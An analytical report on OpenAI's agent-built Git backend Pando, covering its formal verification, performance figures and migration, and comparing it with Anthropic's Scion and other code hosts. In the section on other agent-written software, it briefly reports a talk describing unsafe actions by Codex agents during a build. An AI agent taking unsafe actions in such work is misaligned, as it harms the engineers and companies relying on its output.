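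The engineer had a good deal of help. Taylor Blau and Ted Nyman, who co-wrote OpenAI's post with the engineer, had both worked at GitHub. In GitHub's 2021 post on repacking large repositories, Blau explained that reachability bitmaps at the time worked only if a repository had a single packfile. Pando has to answer quickly while keeping many packfiles, and Blau had years of experience with this problem, which is one of Pando's central ones. The engineer could also start from Git's documented protocol, existing cloud storage and the published designs of other Git hosts.

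The agents' computing costs are missing as well. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. At that rate, ten five-day weeks would cost $120,000. Pando may have cost much more, since a team of agents wrote nearly all of it.

### An order of events that loses a commit

OpenNET reports that the agents used TLA+ and Lean for formal verification. TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker then explores the states those steps can reach, in every possible order, and looks for one that breaks a given rule. Lean is a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A person or an AI writes a proof that a rule always holds, and Lean checks every step.

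OpenNET doesn't say which tool OpenAI used to check each of Pando's properties. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a package of instructions for coding agents, follows the usual split. It uses TLA+ to check what happens when the steps of several processes interleave, and Lean to prove invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state.

The most important invariant for Pando is the rule behind its causal consistency, that no ref becomes visible before its objects are safely stored. If S is again the set of stored objects that readers can find, and v(r) is the commit that ref r points to, then at every moment and for every ref,

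R(v(r)) ⊆ S.

A server that moved `main` before it had stored C2's packfile would break this rule, but a careful reviewer would probably notice that mistake.

Other mistakes are harder to see. Suppose a cleanup program deletes packfiles that no ref has needed for two weeks. Suppose also that the server skips an upload if cloud storage already has an identical packfile. Both are sensible ways to save resources, but together they can lose a commit. In this invented case:

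1. A developer pushes C2. The server stores the packfile and then crashes before it moves `main`.
2. The developer goes on holiday. Fifteen days later, the cleanup program sees that no ref leads to the packfile and picks it for deletion.
3. The developer returns and pushes C2 again. The server finds the old packfile and skips the upload.
4. The cleanup program deletes the packfile.
5. The server moves `main` to C2, which no longer exists.

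The two-week wait doesn't help, because the packfile is old even though the push is new.

Steps 2 to 5 can happen in six orders, because the cleanup program must pick the file before deleting it, and the server must find the file before moving `main`.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick, delete, find, move | Safe, because the server finds no file and uploads it again |
| Find, move, pick, delete | Safe, because the cleanup program sees that `main` needs the file and keeps it |
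| Pick, find, delete, move | C2 is lost |
| Pick, find, move, delete | C2 is lost |
| Find, pick, delete, move | C2 is lost |
| Find, pick, move, delete | C2 is lost |

Four of the six orders lose the commit, but an ordinary test would rarely produce any of them. A push takes seconds, and the cleanup program might run once a day, so one process nearly always finishes before the other begins. A model checker tries all six orders and reports the exact sequence that broke the rule, so the engineer can see what to fix.

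In one repair, the server renews the packfile's date when it finds the file, and the storage service rejects a deletion if the date has changed since the cleanup program picked the file. With both changes, all six orders are safe.

The number of possible orders grows quickly as processes and steps are added. The steps of three processes with five steps each can run in 15! / (5! × 5! × 5!) = 756,756 different orders. Many of these pass through the same states, so a model checker doesn't have to run each one from start to finish, but engineers still have to keep the model small, such as two servers, three branches and four pushes.

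### What a proof adds

A proof in Lean can cover any number of servers, branches and pushes. It usually works by induction, showing that the rule holds in an empty repository and that no step can break it.

In the example, the rule about refs is too weak for this method. When the cleanup program deletes the packfile in step 4, no ref leads to C2 yet, so the rule still holds. It fails only in step 5. The proof therefore needs a stronger rule, which also protects objects that an unfinished push is relying on. For every ref r, and every push of a commit n that has passed its check for stored objects,

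R(v(r)) ⊆ S and R(n) ⊆ S.

In the faulty design, step 4 breaks this stronger rule, so nobody can complete the proof. After the repair, every step preserves it.

Lean suits AI agents because it rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so people don't have to trust the agent, even when the proof is long and hard to read. They can concentrate on the rule, the definitions and the assumptions. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) interviews Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, about how AI is making formal verification more accessible and specifications more important.

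An agent can still get the specification wrong. For example, it might define a packfile as "stored" once the upload has started, or R(n) as the commit alone, without its directories and files. Lean could then accept a valid proof without showing that developers can get their code back. Someone who understands Git therefore has to read the definitions, which takes far less time than reading the whole server's code.

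### Why the Rust code can still be wrong

A model of Pando is written separately from the Rust program, so the two can differ. In the model, the server might wait for the upload to finish before it moves `main`, while in the program it starts the upload in the background and moves `main` without waiting. Rust's compiler would still accept the program. It prevents many memory errors, including two threads changing the same data at once without coordination, but it doesn't check when a server may update a branch.

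The model also depends on assumptions about other systems. These might include that cloud storage never loses a file after confirming the upload, and that the database never accepts two competing updates to a branch. The wrong database setting could make the second assumption false, and the proof would no longer apply. Models usually leave out other problems, such as damaged packfiles and running out of memory. When agents change the program later, somebody has to update the model, or it will describe a version that OpenAI no longer runs.

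Some tools check the program itself. Pi's package uses Kani to check individual Rust functions for inputs up to a set size. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft Research. People agree on what the software should do, an agent writes the code with a proof, and a tool called Verus checks the proof. Tests cover what the proof can't. Engineers can also translate Rust code into Lean and prove properties of the translation.

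The only formal tools OpenNET mentions for Pando are TLA+ and Lean, so the formal work is probably stronger evidence for the design than for the code. Evidence that the code is reliable comes more from ordinary tests and months of use. An especially useful test would send the same random pushes and fetches to Pando and to an ordinary Git server, interrupt both partway through operations, and compare the resulting repositories. Because Git identifies every object by its content, a program can detect missing or damaged objects.

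### Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI also used its AI model GPT-6 Astra for formal checking and its security programme, Daybreak, to test Pando against attacks. Both became publicly available after Pando went live.

新浪网's *2000 美元！AI 攻克 10 大菲尔兹奖级难题，62 页手稿公开* (2026) still described Astra as OpenAI's next-generation model on 5 August. The Chinese news report said Astra had made breakthroughs on ten long-standing mathematical problems, so the model was a natural choice for writing proofs. OpenAI could have used an early version internally, but a version from before April would have existed at least three months before that announcement. Most or all of Astra's work on Pando therefore probably came after the launch, and the agents that wrote the first version must have relied mainly on older models.

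A late proof is still useful. If the design hasn't changed since April, it covers both the system OpenAI launched and the current one. If Astra found a fault instead, engineers could check the repository for damage by following every ref and looking for missing objects. Some faults would be harder to detect. For example, if Pando had confirmed a push and then lost the ref update, the repository would look complete, and perhaps only the developer would notice the missing commit.

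The Daybreak testing is harder to date. OpenAI unveiled Daybreak on 12 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*, so testing under that name most likely took place after that. But OpenAI may have used parts of the programme, which includes the code-review assistant Codex Security, on Pando before it named the whole programme.

According to The Hacker News (2026), Daybreak uses Codex Security to examine a repository. Codex Security builds an editable model of the likely threats and concentrates on realistic ways to attack the most important code. It then tests possible vulnerabilities in an isolated environment and proposes fixes. OpenAI also offers Daybreak Red, a set of specialised models for authorised penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system.

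Such tests can find problems that a proof's assumptions rule out. For example, a model of Pando might assume that every client sends all the objects the server lacks. But an attacker could push a commit and leave out one of its directories. If the server didn't check for the missing directory, the branch would become visible, and then fetching it would fail for everyone. An attacker might also send a tiny packfile that expands to fill the server's memory, which a model of the order of events would not cover.

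The fact that OpenAI ran these tests is only modest evidence that Pando is secure. It would be more informative to know how many flaws the tests found, how severe they were, and how many OpenAI fixed. OpenAI makes this point about Daybreak in general, writing that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone".

### Other software that agents wrote at OpenAI

Before Pando, OpenAI had already used Codex to build an internal product, which Lopopolo described in February 2026. Codex wrote all the application's code, as well as the tests, documentation and CI configuration. According to ZenML's *Extreme Harness Engineering* (2026), the product was a desktop application with more than a million lines of code, and each engineer's agents produced five to ten pull requests a day. The agents reviewed these requests and resolved conflicts between them. StationLM's *Extreme Harness Engineering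 for Token Billionaires* (2026), a podcast summary from April, describes the work as having "0% human review".

Reading all the code would have been nearly impossible for one engineer. A million lines in five months is about 10,000 lines per working day. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, one day's code would take 25 hours to read.

Lopopolo acknowledges that the product sometimes breaks and then gets fixed. That is acceptable for an application with internal users and a few outside testers, but it would be much less so for the only server that holds a company's code, where one bad deletion could destroy work. This explains why OpenAI would put more effort into proofs and attack tests for Pando, and why one engineer took responsibility for the core design.

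InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Brian Yang of OpenAI, who said that Codex agents had built OpenAI's advertising product for ChatGPT without human-written code. The talk's title gives the schedule as six weeks. Yang's team used several layers of tests, kept agents in sandboxes, and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang also described failures, including sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents, and recommended adopting the method gradually.

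These projects are good evidence that agents can write most of the code for serious products at an AI company. Pando is the strongest case technically, because a storage system has to handle many simultaneous writes without losing data, and the whole company now depends on it. The projects are weaker evidence of how often such projects succeed, since OpenAI sells Codex and has little reason to write about failures.

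The time the agents saved is also hard to estimate, because OpenAI didn't build a second version of Pando without them for comparison. Suppose six engineers would have needed a year, or 312 engineer-weeks. If one person did all the human work in ten weeks, the agents made that person about 31 times as productive. If three colleagues also each spent half their time on the project during those ten weeks, the human total is 25 engineer-weeks and the gain is still about 12-fold.

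### When agents work without help

OpenAI's own measurements look less impressive at first. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 23% of the time in March, when work on Pando was under way, and 46% in October. Success in October also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs trained models for users.

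Git backends and model-serving code are different kinds of server software, but both must be fast and reliable, so the 25% is a reasonable warning against leaving an agent to do such a job unsupervised. For Pando, OpenAI instead had an engineer supply the design, so agents could work on smaller pieces with clear requirements.

A rough calculation shows how much this can help. Take a three-hour task that an agent completes 23% of the time, and suppose that a fatal mistake is equally likely at any point. If an engineer divides the task into six half-hour pieces, the agent's chance of completing each one is

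0.23^(1/6) ≈ 78%.

Doing all six pieces without a check still succeeds only 23% of the time. With a test after each piece, the agent can repeat only the pieces that failed. It then needs an average of 7.7 half-hour attempts, or a little under four hours of work at a person's pace. Repeating the whole task until it succeeded would take an average of 13 hours.

Real failures are less random than this. An agent that misunderstands Git's rules for deleting objects may make the same mistake in every attempt, in which case more attempts won't help. The engineer's design matters most in such cases, because it can settle the difficult question before the agent starts. For Pando, the design included the decisions to order each branch separately and to reuse pushed packfiles. The ten-week schedule is therefore compatible with a low success rate for unaided agents, but it doesn't show that agents could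 have made those decisions themselves.

Repeated attempts also make the quality of the tests more important. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at various pieces of code and 25% are correct. If the tests accept all 250 correct attempts and one in ten of the 750 wrong ones, 75 of the 325 accepted pieces are faulty, or 23%. If the tests accept only one in a hundred wrong attempts, the faulty share falls to about 3%. An engineer who doesn't read every line can therefore get much more reliable code by improving the tests, even if the agents don't improve.

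## Moving the repository to Pando and measuring the effect

Pando began to carry real development traffic in April 2026, and by 2 November all development in the monorepo ran on it, so the move took about seven months at most. OpenAI's post has a section on deploying Pando, but OpenNET, Nesbitt and 听雨 say very little about the move in their reports. They don't describe how OpenAI copied the repository, how long the old and new servers ran side by side, how engineers compared the results, whether OpenAI could have gone back to the old servers, or what went wrong.

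Nesbitt reports that Pando answers a fetch with an empty packfile and a list of addresses where the client can download the real ones. A stock Git client doesn't accept such addresses until someone changes a setting. To move the repository, OpenAI therefore had to either change that setting on developers' machines and in CI, or let Pando send ordinary packfiles to clients without it.

### Changing servers without losing a push

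Copying the history is the easy part of replacing any Git server. Git objects never change, so engineers can copy years of them while the old server keeps running. They can then use each object's ID to check that it arrived undamaged.

Refs are harder to move because they keep changing. If both servers accepted pushes during the changeover, trunk could end up with two histories, so only one server at a time may set where a branch points.

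Going back to the old server raises a similar problem. If the new server fails after a week, the old one will be missing that week's commits unless the new server has been forwarding every push to it. With forwarding, the overloaded old server still has to take in every push, though it no longer has to answer fetches.

When GitHub replaced the code that computes merges, it ran the old and new code on the same merges for a fraction of its traffic and compared the results (*Scaling merge-ort across GitHub*, 2023). Users kept getting the old code's result, so mistakes in the new code did not affect them.

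Engineers could test fetches from a new Git server in the same way. With Pando, they would have to compare the objects the client ends up with, because Pando's packfiles differ from those an ordinary server would build. Pushes are harder to compare. If two developers race to update a branch, their pushes may reach the two servers in a different order, and each server may correctly accept a different one. Somebody therefore has to investigate each mismatch to find out whether it is an error.

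An engineer deciding whether to approve the move would care more about the number of unexplained mismatches than about any speed figure, because a server that loses commits is unusable, while a slow push is only a nuisance.

### The 80% fall in push time

OpenAI reports that the median push takes nearly 80% less time than before. 新智元's *OpenAI收购神秘团队！奥特曼要在Codex里再造一个GitHub* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the same result as a nearly fivefold speedup (1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5). It adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicised the results.

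A fall of this size is plausible. According to Nesbitt, the median packfile from a push that creates a branch is smaller than 20 KiB, which takes about 3 milliseconds to upload at 50 megabits per second. Nearly all the time in a typical push must therefore go to other steps, such as connecting, listing refs, checking the new objects and updating the branch, most of which a better server can speed up.

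InfoQ attributes the gain to coordinating each branch separately and reusing packfiles. Pando also advertises only trunk, which may have helped just as much. If the monorepo had 50,000 branches and each took 100 bytes to advertise, an ordinary server would send 5 megabytes before every push, taking 0.8 seconds at 50 megabits per second, while Pando would send almost nothing. OpenAI could have gotten some of this benefit without a new backend, because Git lets servers hide refs from clients.

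The median can also fall without any push getting faster. Suppose a push takes 4 seconds from a laptop and 1 second from a machine in a data centre. If laptops make 60% of the pushes, the median is 4 seconds. If agents in the data centre then push so much more that the laptops' share drops to 30%, the median falls by 75%, to 1 second, on the same server. Agents' share of OpenAI's pushes probably grew during 2026, so some of the improvement may have come from this shift.

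The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. If the median push took 2 seconds in normal times, 5 seconds during the crisis and 1 second with Pando, it fell by 80% from the crisis level but only 50% from the normal level. And if the old backend was GitHub, moving to servers closer to OpenAI's own machines would have shortened every network round trip, whatever software those servers ran.

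OpenAI's commit figures imply average growth of about 30% a quarter. At that rate, the company made 70% more commits in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first. Pando would then have been faster despite a heavier load, and a comparison at equal load would show a larger improvement. The changes to the Git client that OpenNET lists also don't explain the faster pushes well, because most of them concern fetches.

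OpenAI could separate Pando's effect from most other effects by randomly assigning similar machines to the two servers and comparing the results from the same week. A gradual move is a good opportunity for this test.

Even a fair comparison of medians doesn't show how long the slowest pushes take. If slow pushes occur at random, an agent that makes 50 pushes has about a 40% chance that at least one is among the slowest 1%. Nesbitt reports that the team behind Enroute, another Git server, published a 99th-percentile push time of 83 seconds, so one push in a hundred took at least that long. In that case, 2,048 clients were writing at once across 100,000 repositories, and late messages between the servers had set off thousands of elections to choose new leaders. The team has since redesigned the system.

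### More reliable merges

OpenNET reports that merges became significantly more reliable but gives no percentage. The earlier low of under 90% most likely refers to merges too, although 新智元 applies it to OpenAI's internal Git system as a whole.

The size of the improvement matters. In the invented company with 500 merges a day, a 90% success rate means 50 failures a day. At 99% there are 5, and at 99.9% there is one every two days. An engineer would also need to know what counts as a failure. Some merges fail because two people edited the same line or a test found a bug, and no backend can prevent that. The success rate will also look better if a merge that succeeds on a second try counts as a success.

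Reliable merges are probably worth more to OpenAI than fast pushes. Suppose each change takes four pushes, and Pando cuts each push from 5 seconds to 1. That saves 16 seconds per change. Now suppose one merge attempt in ten fails, and every failure means repeating ten minutes of tests. The average delay per change is

(1 / 0.9 − 1) × 600 seconds ≈ 67 seconds.

Eliminating those failures would save four times as much waiting time as the faster pushes do, and it would reduce the load on the CI machines. Part of the improvement may have come from changes elsewhere, such as in the merge queue. But a likely cause of the failures is that the old servers were too slow to finish merges, and Pando addresses that directly.

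### A petabyte a day

Pando sends nearly a petabyte of Git data a day and has sent more than 57 terabytes in one hour, according to *OpenAI Pando*. A petabyte a day averages 11.6 gigabytes per second, and 57 terabytes an hour averages 15.8.

The busiest hour is only about 1.4 times the average. Even at the peak rate, Pando would need more than 17 hours to send a petabyte, so the traffic must continue well beyond a normal working day. Agents and automated jobs would produce that pattern, though staff in several time zones could contribute.

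An hourly peak doesn't reveal short bursts. If 1,000 CI jobs each download 30 megabytes within the same five seconds, they need 6 gigabytes per second for that time but add only 30 gigabytes to the hour's total.

Total traffic is also a poor guide to how many requests Pando answers. Nesbitt cites an engineer at the data company Databricks, whose monorepo has 20 to 50 gigabytes of history on its main branch. A petabyte of traffic could come from 20,000 to 50,000 full clones of a repository that size, or from 25 million downloads of 40 megabytes each. Anthropic's CI copies code about 25 million times a day.

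If Pando sends 30 megabytes for every 20 that a client needs, as in the earlier example of 1,000 CI jobs, a third of the daily petabyte is redundant and clients need only about 670 terabytes. OpenAI's work on "explicit haves" could therefore reduce traffic while improving the service.

The petabyte is the data Pando sends out, and much of it is the same history going to many machines. A million pushes of 20 KiB would bring in only about 20 gigabytes of new data. One OpenNET reader found the petabyte figure believable because OpenAI has had tens of thousands of agents working in parallel on a single project. Another asked whether OpenAI was producing masses of AI slop or its AI was using Git as a file dump. The small median packfile is evidence against the file-dump theory, although a minority of pushes could still contain enormous files.

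The Databricks engineer raised a more serious point about Anthropic that also applies to OpenAI. Anthropic ran several hundred mirrors, or server copies of its repository, at its peak. Databricks serves its CI from fewer than ten, together with reference repositories that it refreshes every two hours. A job that starts from one of these reference repositories downloads only the most recent commits. If many of OpenAI's jobs start with an empty disk, the company could avoid much of the petabyte by doing the same. If they already start from recent copies, the petabyte represents a very large number of fetches, and Pando's performance is more impressive. OpenAI could settle this by publishing separate totals for clones and fetches.

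The cache figures are more informative about Pando's design. Clients download packfiles from a cache in their own region, and Nesbitt says its hit rate is above 99% of requests. This is good evidence that clients reuse the same packfiles. If the cache also supplies more than 99% of the data, less than 10 terabytes a day has to come from cloud storage.

A 1% miss rate can affect many fetches, because one fetch may need several packfiles. If misses occur at random, a client that needs 27 packfiles has a 24% chance of at least one cache miss. Real misses are probably concentrated in old and newly merged packfiles, so some clients would encounter them often and others rarely.

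### What an engineer would still ask for

The reports by OpenNET and Nesbitt omit several figures that an engineer considering a similar system for another company would want.

| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Push times in seconds | How much waiting the 80% removes |
| Slowest 1% of pushes | Whether some users still have long delays |
| Fetch and clone times | Whether clients can use their full network speed, one of Pando's main aims |
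| Number and type of servers | Whether the gain comes from the design or from more machines |
| Daily cost | Whether a cheaper remedy would have been enough |
| Outages and lost commits | Whether the company can depend on Pando |

Push times in seconds would be the easiest to provide. An 80% cut saves 8 seconds if a push used to take 10, but only 0.4 seconds if it took half a second. Over 2,000 pushes a day, that saves about four and a half hours of waiting in the first case and 13 minutes in the second.

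A company can make almost any overloaded service faster by adding machines, so the most useful figure for Pando would be the number of pushes and fetches per server before and after the move. Nesbitt reports that GitHub has added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage this year, but GitHub also does much more than store code.

The cost of the traffic depends on where the data travels. If a cloud provider charged 2 cents a gigabyte for data sent between regions, a petabyte a day would cost $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year, if all of it crossed regions. If only 1% did, the cost would be $200 a day. The regional caches may therefore save a lot of money as well as time.

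An outage would barely affect the figures that OpenAI emphasises. 听雨 reports that a GitHub failure on 17 August lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, about 1% of the month. If Pando failed for that long, no push would finish during the outage, but the month's median would hardly change.

OpenAI decided to put the whole monorepo on Pando, which suggests that its engineers found the early results acceptable, since a long failure would stop much of the company's work. Rare faults take longer to rule out. At most 215 days passed between Pando's first live traffic and OpenAI's post. Even without a serious fault in that time, an engineer could say with 95% confidence only that such faults occur less often than about once every 72 days.

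## Choosing between keeping Git and replacing it

Anthropic had much the same problem as OpenAI and solved it by replacing Git with Scion, a version-control system it built for its own monorepo and described in October 2026. Few other companies have comparable traffic, but the two projects help show when a better Git server is enough.

### How Scion works

An ordinary Git clone is a complete repository, so a developer can commit, compare versions and read history without a connection, but Anthropic made little use of this. *Anthropic Scion* (Park, 2026), a Korean walkthrough of the company's post, says Anthropic already treated one copy of the repository as authoritative. Most of the repository's clients were agents and automated jobs, which are always online. Scion therefore assumes a connection and does most of the work on the server. Willison thinks it sounds like a return to centralised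 systems such as Subversion, which many programmers used before Git.

An agent's change goes through roughly these steps:

1. The client downloads the files the agent needs. By default, the working copy either holds only part of the repository or fetches each file when a program opens it. A job that only needs to query the history can use an API and skip the working copy.
2. The agent edits the files, and the client sends the new content to the server.
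3. The server creates the commit, which Anthropic calls a changeset, and other clients can see it immediately.
4. When the change is ready to merge, the server rebases it, which means placing it on top of the latest trunk.

A Git commit points to a tree of the whole project, while a Scion changeset lists only the files that differ from its parent, with a pointer to each file's content. If an agent edits a file five directories deep, Git creates a blob, a commit and six trees. Scion stores the new content and a changeset with one entry.

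These short lists also help with rebasing. If trunk has changed only files that aren't on a changeset's list, a server can move the changeset without merging any text. Two changes to different files can still break each other, for example if one renames a function that the other calls, so tests are still needed.

Rebasing on the server matters at Anthropic's pace of 30,000 merges a day, which moves trunk every 2.9 seconds on average. If developers pushed directly to trunk and each attempt took six seconds, as in the earlier example, 88% of attempts would fail. A merge queue on a Git host also avoids this race.

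Lists of changes are inconvenient for other questions. To compare trunk with last week's version, a program would have to read about 210,000 changesets. Scion therefore builds extra indexes, which Anthropic calls derived data. The index entry D for changeset c depends only on c and the entries for its parents:

D(c) = f(c, D(p₁), D(p₂), …)

The server can build "blame", the record of who last changed each line, by copying the parent's record and updating the lines that c changed. It can do this immediately or when someone requests the record.

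Scion has no packfiles and no server with a full copy of the repository, so there is nothing to repack. Anthropic reports that its checkout servers need 200 times less processing power and memory than its Git mirrors did.

### The load that led Anthropic to leave Git

Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. That rate doubled about every five weeks, while OpenAI's commits have doubled every eight months on average since early 2024. The history of Anthropic's main branch takes up almost 100 gigabytes, and a compressed working copy takes up more than 25 gigabytes. With 25 million CI checkouts a day, traffic would exceed 600 petabytes a day if every job downloaded all the files.

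No real company would do that. The table below shows how much the total depends on what each job downloads. It assumes that a job needs 2% of the files and each merge adds 20 kilobytes.

| What each job downloads | Per checkout | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 100 GB | 2,500 PB |
| All current files | 25 GB | 625 PB |
| The 2% of files it needs | 500 MB | 12.5 PB |
| All changes from the last hour | 25 MB | 625 TB |
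| Changes from the last hour to files it needs | 0.5 MB | 12.5 TB |

Git can already make most of these savings. Besides partial clones, it offers shallow clones, which omit old history, and sparse checkouts, which omit unneeded directories. Anthropic used these features, along with several hundred mirrors and ready-made snapshots. The 600 petabytes is therefore the size of the problem, and Scion actually saved much less.

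These measures became less effective as merges became more frequent. A snapshot refreshed every two hours ends up about 200 merges behind at 2,500 merges a day, and 2,500 behind at 30,000. Commands such as diff and blame were also hard to support in partial clones, because they need history that the client doesn't have. This limitation is the strongest technical reason for Scion, which handles such queries on the server.

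The 200-fold saving is weaker evidence against Git because it depends on how efficient the mirrors were. The Databricks engineer questioned whether Anthropic needed several hundred mirrors. If Anthropic had needed only a tenth as many, Scion's advantage would have been 20-fold. That would still be large, but Databricks may have far fewer checkouts.

### What each company gave up

| | Pando | Scion |
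|---|---|---|
| Without a connection | Developers can commit and read downloaded history | Developers can edit downloaded files but not commit |
| Existing Git tools | Most keep working | Teams must adapt or replace them |
| Data per checkout | Whole packfiles, some of it redundant | The files the client needs |
| Effort | One lead engineer, ten weeks to first live traffic | Seven people, five months including migration |
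| Benefit to outsiders | Improvements to the Git client | Published ideas |

InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) describes the ability to work offline as the main thing Scion sacrifices. When asked about this on Hacker News, a Scion engineer replied that offline work wasn't important because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is by far the heaviest user and has to be online anyway. That is a good reason for agents, but it doesn't help engineers who have no connection. Relying on the server also makes outages more disruptive. An agent using Scion can't commit until the server recovers, whereas agents using Pando can keep committing on their own machines and push later.

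Git compatibility probably saved OpenAI more work than any other choice. Editors, build tools and review programs already support Git, and coding models were trained on many examples of its commands. Anthropic built a code-review tool called Antique, as well as code search and a permissions system, in the same five months. A chart that Willison reproduces shows that Antique appeared in late May and had almost fully replaced ordinary pull requests by mid-July. A company with many outside contractors or purchased tools would find such a switch much harder.

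The effort figures aren't directly comparable. Seven people working for five months is at most 35 person-months, but that total includes work on other products and moving the whole monorepo, which OpenAI's ten weeks don't include.

Scion sends less data than Pando does to jobs that need few files, because Pando reuses whole packfiles, and one packfile can mix files a job needs with files it doesn't. This reuse works best for clients that want most of the history. Git's partial clones could reduce the difference if Pando stored file contents separately from commits and trees.

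The companies also treat branches differently. Pando makes it efficient to update thousands of branches independently. Anthropic advises its developers to avoid branches other than trunk and release branches, because all servers must agree on each branch and it expects any such requirement to limit future growth. An agent's unfinished work can instead be a changeset with its own ID and no branch name.

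It makes sense that OpenAI kept Git and Anthropic replaced it. OpenAI's pushes were waiting for each other and its servers were repeating work, and a new backend could fix both problems. OpenAI also sells Codex to programmers who use Git, so improvements to Git may help its customers. Anthropic had already tried most of Git's features for large repositories, and it controls nearly all the programs that access its code. It doesn't plan to release Scion and doesn't present it as a general replacement for Git.

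### Scion's debt to Mononoke

Scion's central ideas had appeared earlier in Mononoke, Meta's source-control server. Rain Paharia, who led the design of Mononoke's data model, published *Anthropic's Scion is heavily inspired by Mononoke* (2026) on the blog sunshowers the day after Anthropic's post. Paharia compared Anthropic's description of derived data with a similar description of Mononoke from 2022. Anthropic had credited Meta's wider system, Sapling, with "hard-won lessons" but had not mentioned Mononoke. Paharia did not object to the copying, since Mononoke is open source, but wrote that the missing credit bordered on plagiarism.

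A day later, Paharia made a stronger charge in *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke* (2026), reporting private confirmation that the copying was deliberate and that some people had worked on both systems. The post also compared Scion's changesets with Mononoke's "Bonsai changesets", which likewise store a list of changed files instead of a pointer to a root tree. According to *Anthropic Scion*, Anthropic added a footnote on 15 October crediting Mononoke and the Bonsai model.

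The Databricks engineer, who has studied Mononoke but never worked at Meta, agrees about the changesets. typesanitizer's *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke* describes them as copied, with credit added only after Paharia's post attracted attention. Other parts of Scion were common knowledge in the field. Nesbitt notes that the engineer also found features such as per-directory permissions and server-side history queries in Mononoke, Perforce or Google's Piper.

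The published descriptions are good evidence that Scion's data model closely follows Mononoke's. The footnote corrects the credit, but it is harder to establish whether Anthropic left it out intentionally, because that depends on private information.

The dispute also affects how impressive Scion's schedule is. In *Anthropic's Scion*, Newman (2026) calls Scion a four-year project completed in five months. Paharia thinks rebuilding a system that Meta had spent ten years developing is less impressive than inventing one, though "still quite an achievement". Meta has already used the data model for years, which is reassuring for a team considering the same design. The team could also study Mononoke's code, which it can't do with Scion's.

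### Hosts a team could buy

GitHub is the easiest option for a team that already uses it. Raman and Celenza presented its new storage architecture on 5 November. It should handle simultaneous pushes much as Pando does, because GitHub planned to have replicas agree on each ref separately. GitHub is also separating the machines that process requests from those that store code, so it can add either kind as needed. A customer should ask whether its repository already runs on the new system.

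Cursor's Origin runs on Continuity, which still puts all pushes to a repository in a single sequence. The limits Martí reports are high enough for nearly any company, although pushes in a large burst would have to queue.

Pierre's Code Storage lets applications store code and track its history with Git. It is probably a better fit for a product that creates a repository for each customer than for a company moving a huge monorepo. Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) doesn't explain how Code Storage handles simultaneous pushes, so a buyer would have to ask about this or test it.

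Cherry Ventures' *The Fourth Generation of Version Control*, an investor's article, reports that Entire, a newer company, reached 586 pushes a second on one repository and about 570,000 clones an hour. Entire's first product keeps fast copies of repositories that stay on GitHub, so for now it mainly helps with fetches and clones. Entire plans to offer its own hosting later, but the article doesn't explain how Entire orders pushes.

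Enroute's developers report 7,600 pushes a second in their own test, which isn't directly comparable to the one in which Pando reached 130 a second with 1,000 clients. Enroute has also published a test with 100,000 repositories. If the 7,600 pushes a second were spread evenly over that many, each repository received only one every 13 seconds. That result would be good evidence of a host's total capacity, but almost no evidence of how it handles a single busy monorepo. Enroute's slowest pushes are also a concern for buyers, because they took a long time in the test with 100,000 repositories.

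A team can compare hosts more fairly by replaying its own busiest hour on each one, with the same mix of branches. It should record how long the slowest 1% of pushes take and how soon a CI job can fetch a new commit. It should also shut down a server partway through and check that every confirmed push survives. Entire's open-source load-testing tool, ForgeMark, could save some of this work.

### OpenAI's plans for Pando

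OpenAI may eventually give outsiders access to Pando or release its server code, according to OpenNET. Two days after describing Pando, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre, whose Trees and Diffs libraries already display files and changes in the Codex app. OpenAI linked the two projects, citing Pando as an example of how the systems around Git need to change as more work happens in parallel.

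The deal makes a hosting service built into Codex more likely. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI will bring Code Storage's features into Codex while existing customers continue to use the service. *OpenAI moves deeper into software infrastructure with Pierre acquisition plan* (Hsiao, 2026) presents the deal as part of a wider competition over where companies store and review code written by AI. But the purchase still needs regulatory approval, and OpenAI hasn't promised to run Code Storage on Pando, so waiting for a built-in service is risky for a team that needs a new host soon.

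OpenAI also wants large groups of agents to edit shared code in real time, but Pando's current design is better suited to agents that work on separate branches. Suppose 100 agents share one branch and each tries to publish a commit every 30 seconds. The branch would have to accept a new commit every 0.3 seconds. If an agent needs one second to fetch the latest commit, add its change and push, only about 4% of attempts would succeed, and the agents would spend most of their time retrying.

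A server that rebases changes itself, like Scion's, could avoid most of these retries. Agents could also share edits before committing them. Nesbitt describes DeltaDB, from the team behind the code editor Zed, which records agents' edits as small operations that can be merged automatically. The agents can then create a Git commit when they finish. Automatic merging guarantees only that everyone ends up with the same text, so the agents still have to test whether the code works. OpenAI could add either method on top of Pando without abandoning Git.

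### How to decide

A team should first measure how much time it loses to Git. If a change waits 40 minutes for tests and 20 seconds for Git, even an instant Git server would shorten the total wait by less than 1%.

If Git causes long waits, an engineer can copy the repository to an idle server and run the same slow operation there. If the operation is fast there, the normal server is overloaded, and tuning, a new host or a new backend could help. If it is still slow, the cause is the amount of data or the work on the client, and a faster server won't help much.

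| What the team measures | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Full clones or repeated packfile builds cause most of the load | Tune the existing setup |
| Pushes to different branches wait while processors are idle | Buy a host that handles them better |
| No available host passes a replay of the busiest hour | Rebuild the backend |
| Jobs stay slow on an idle server, even with small, recent checkouts | Consider leaving Git |

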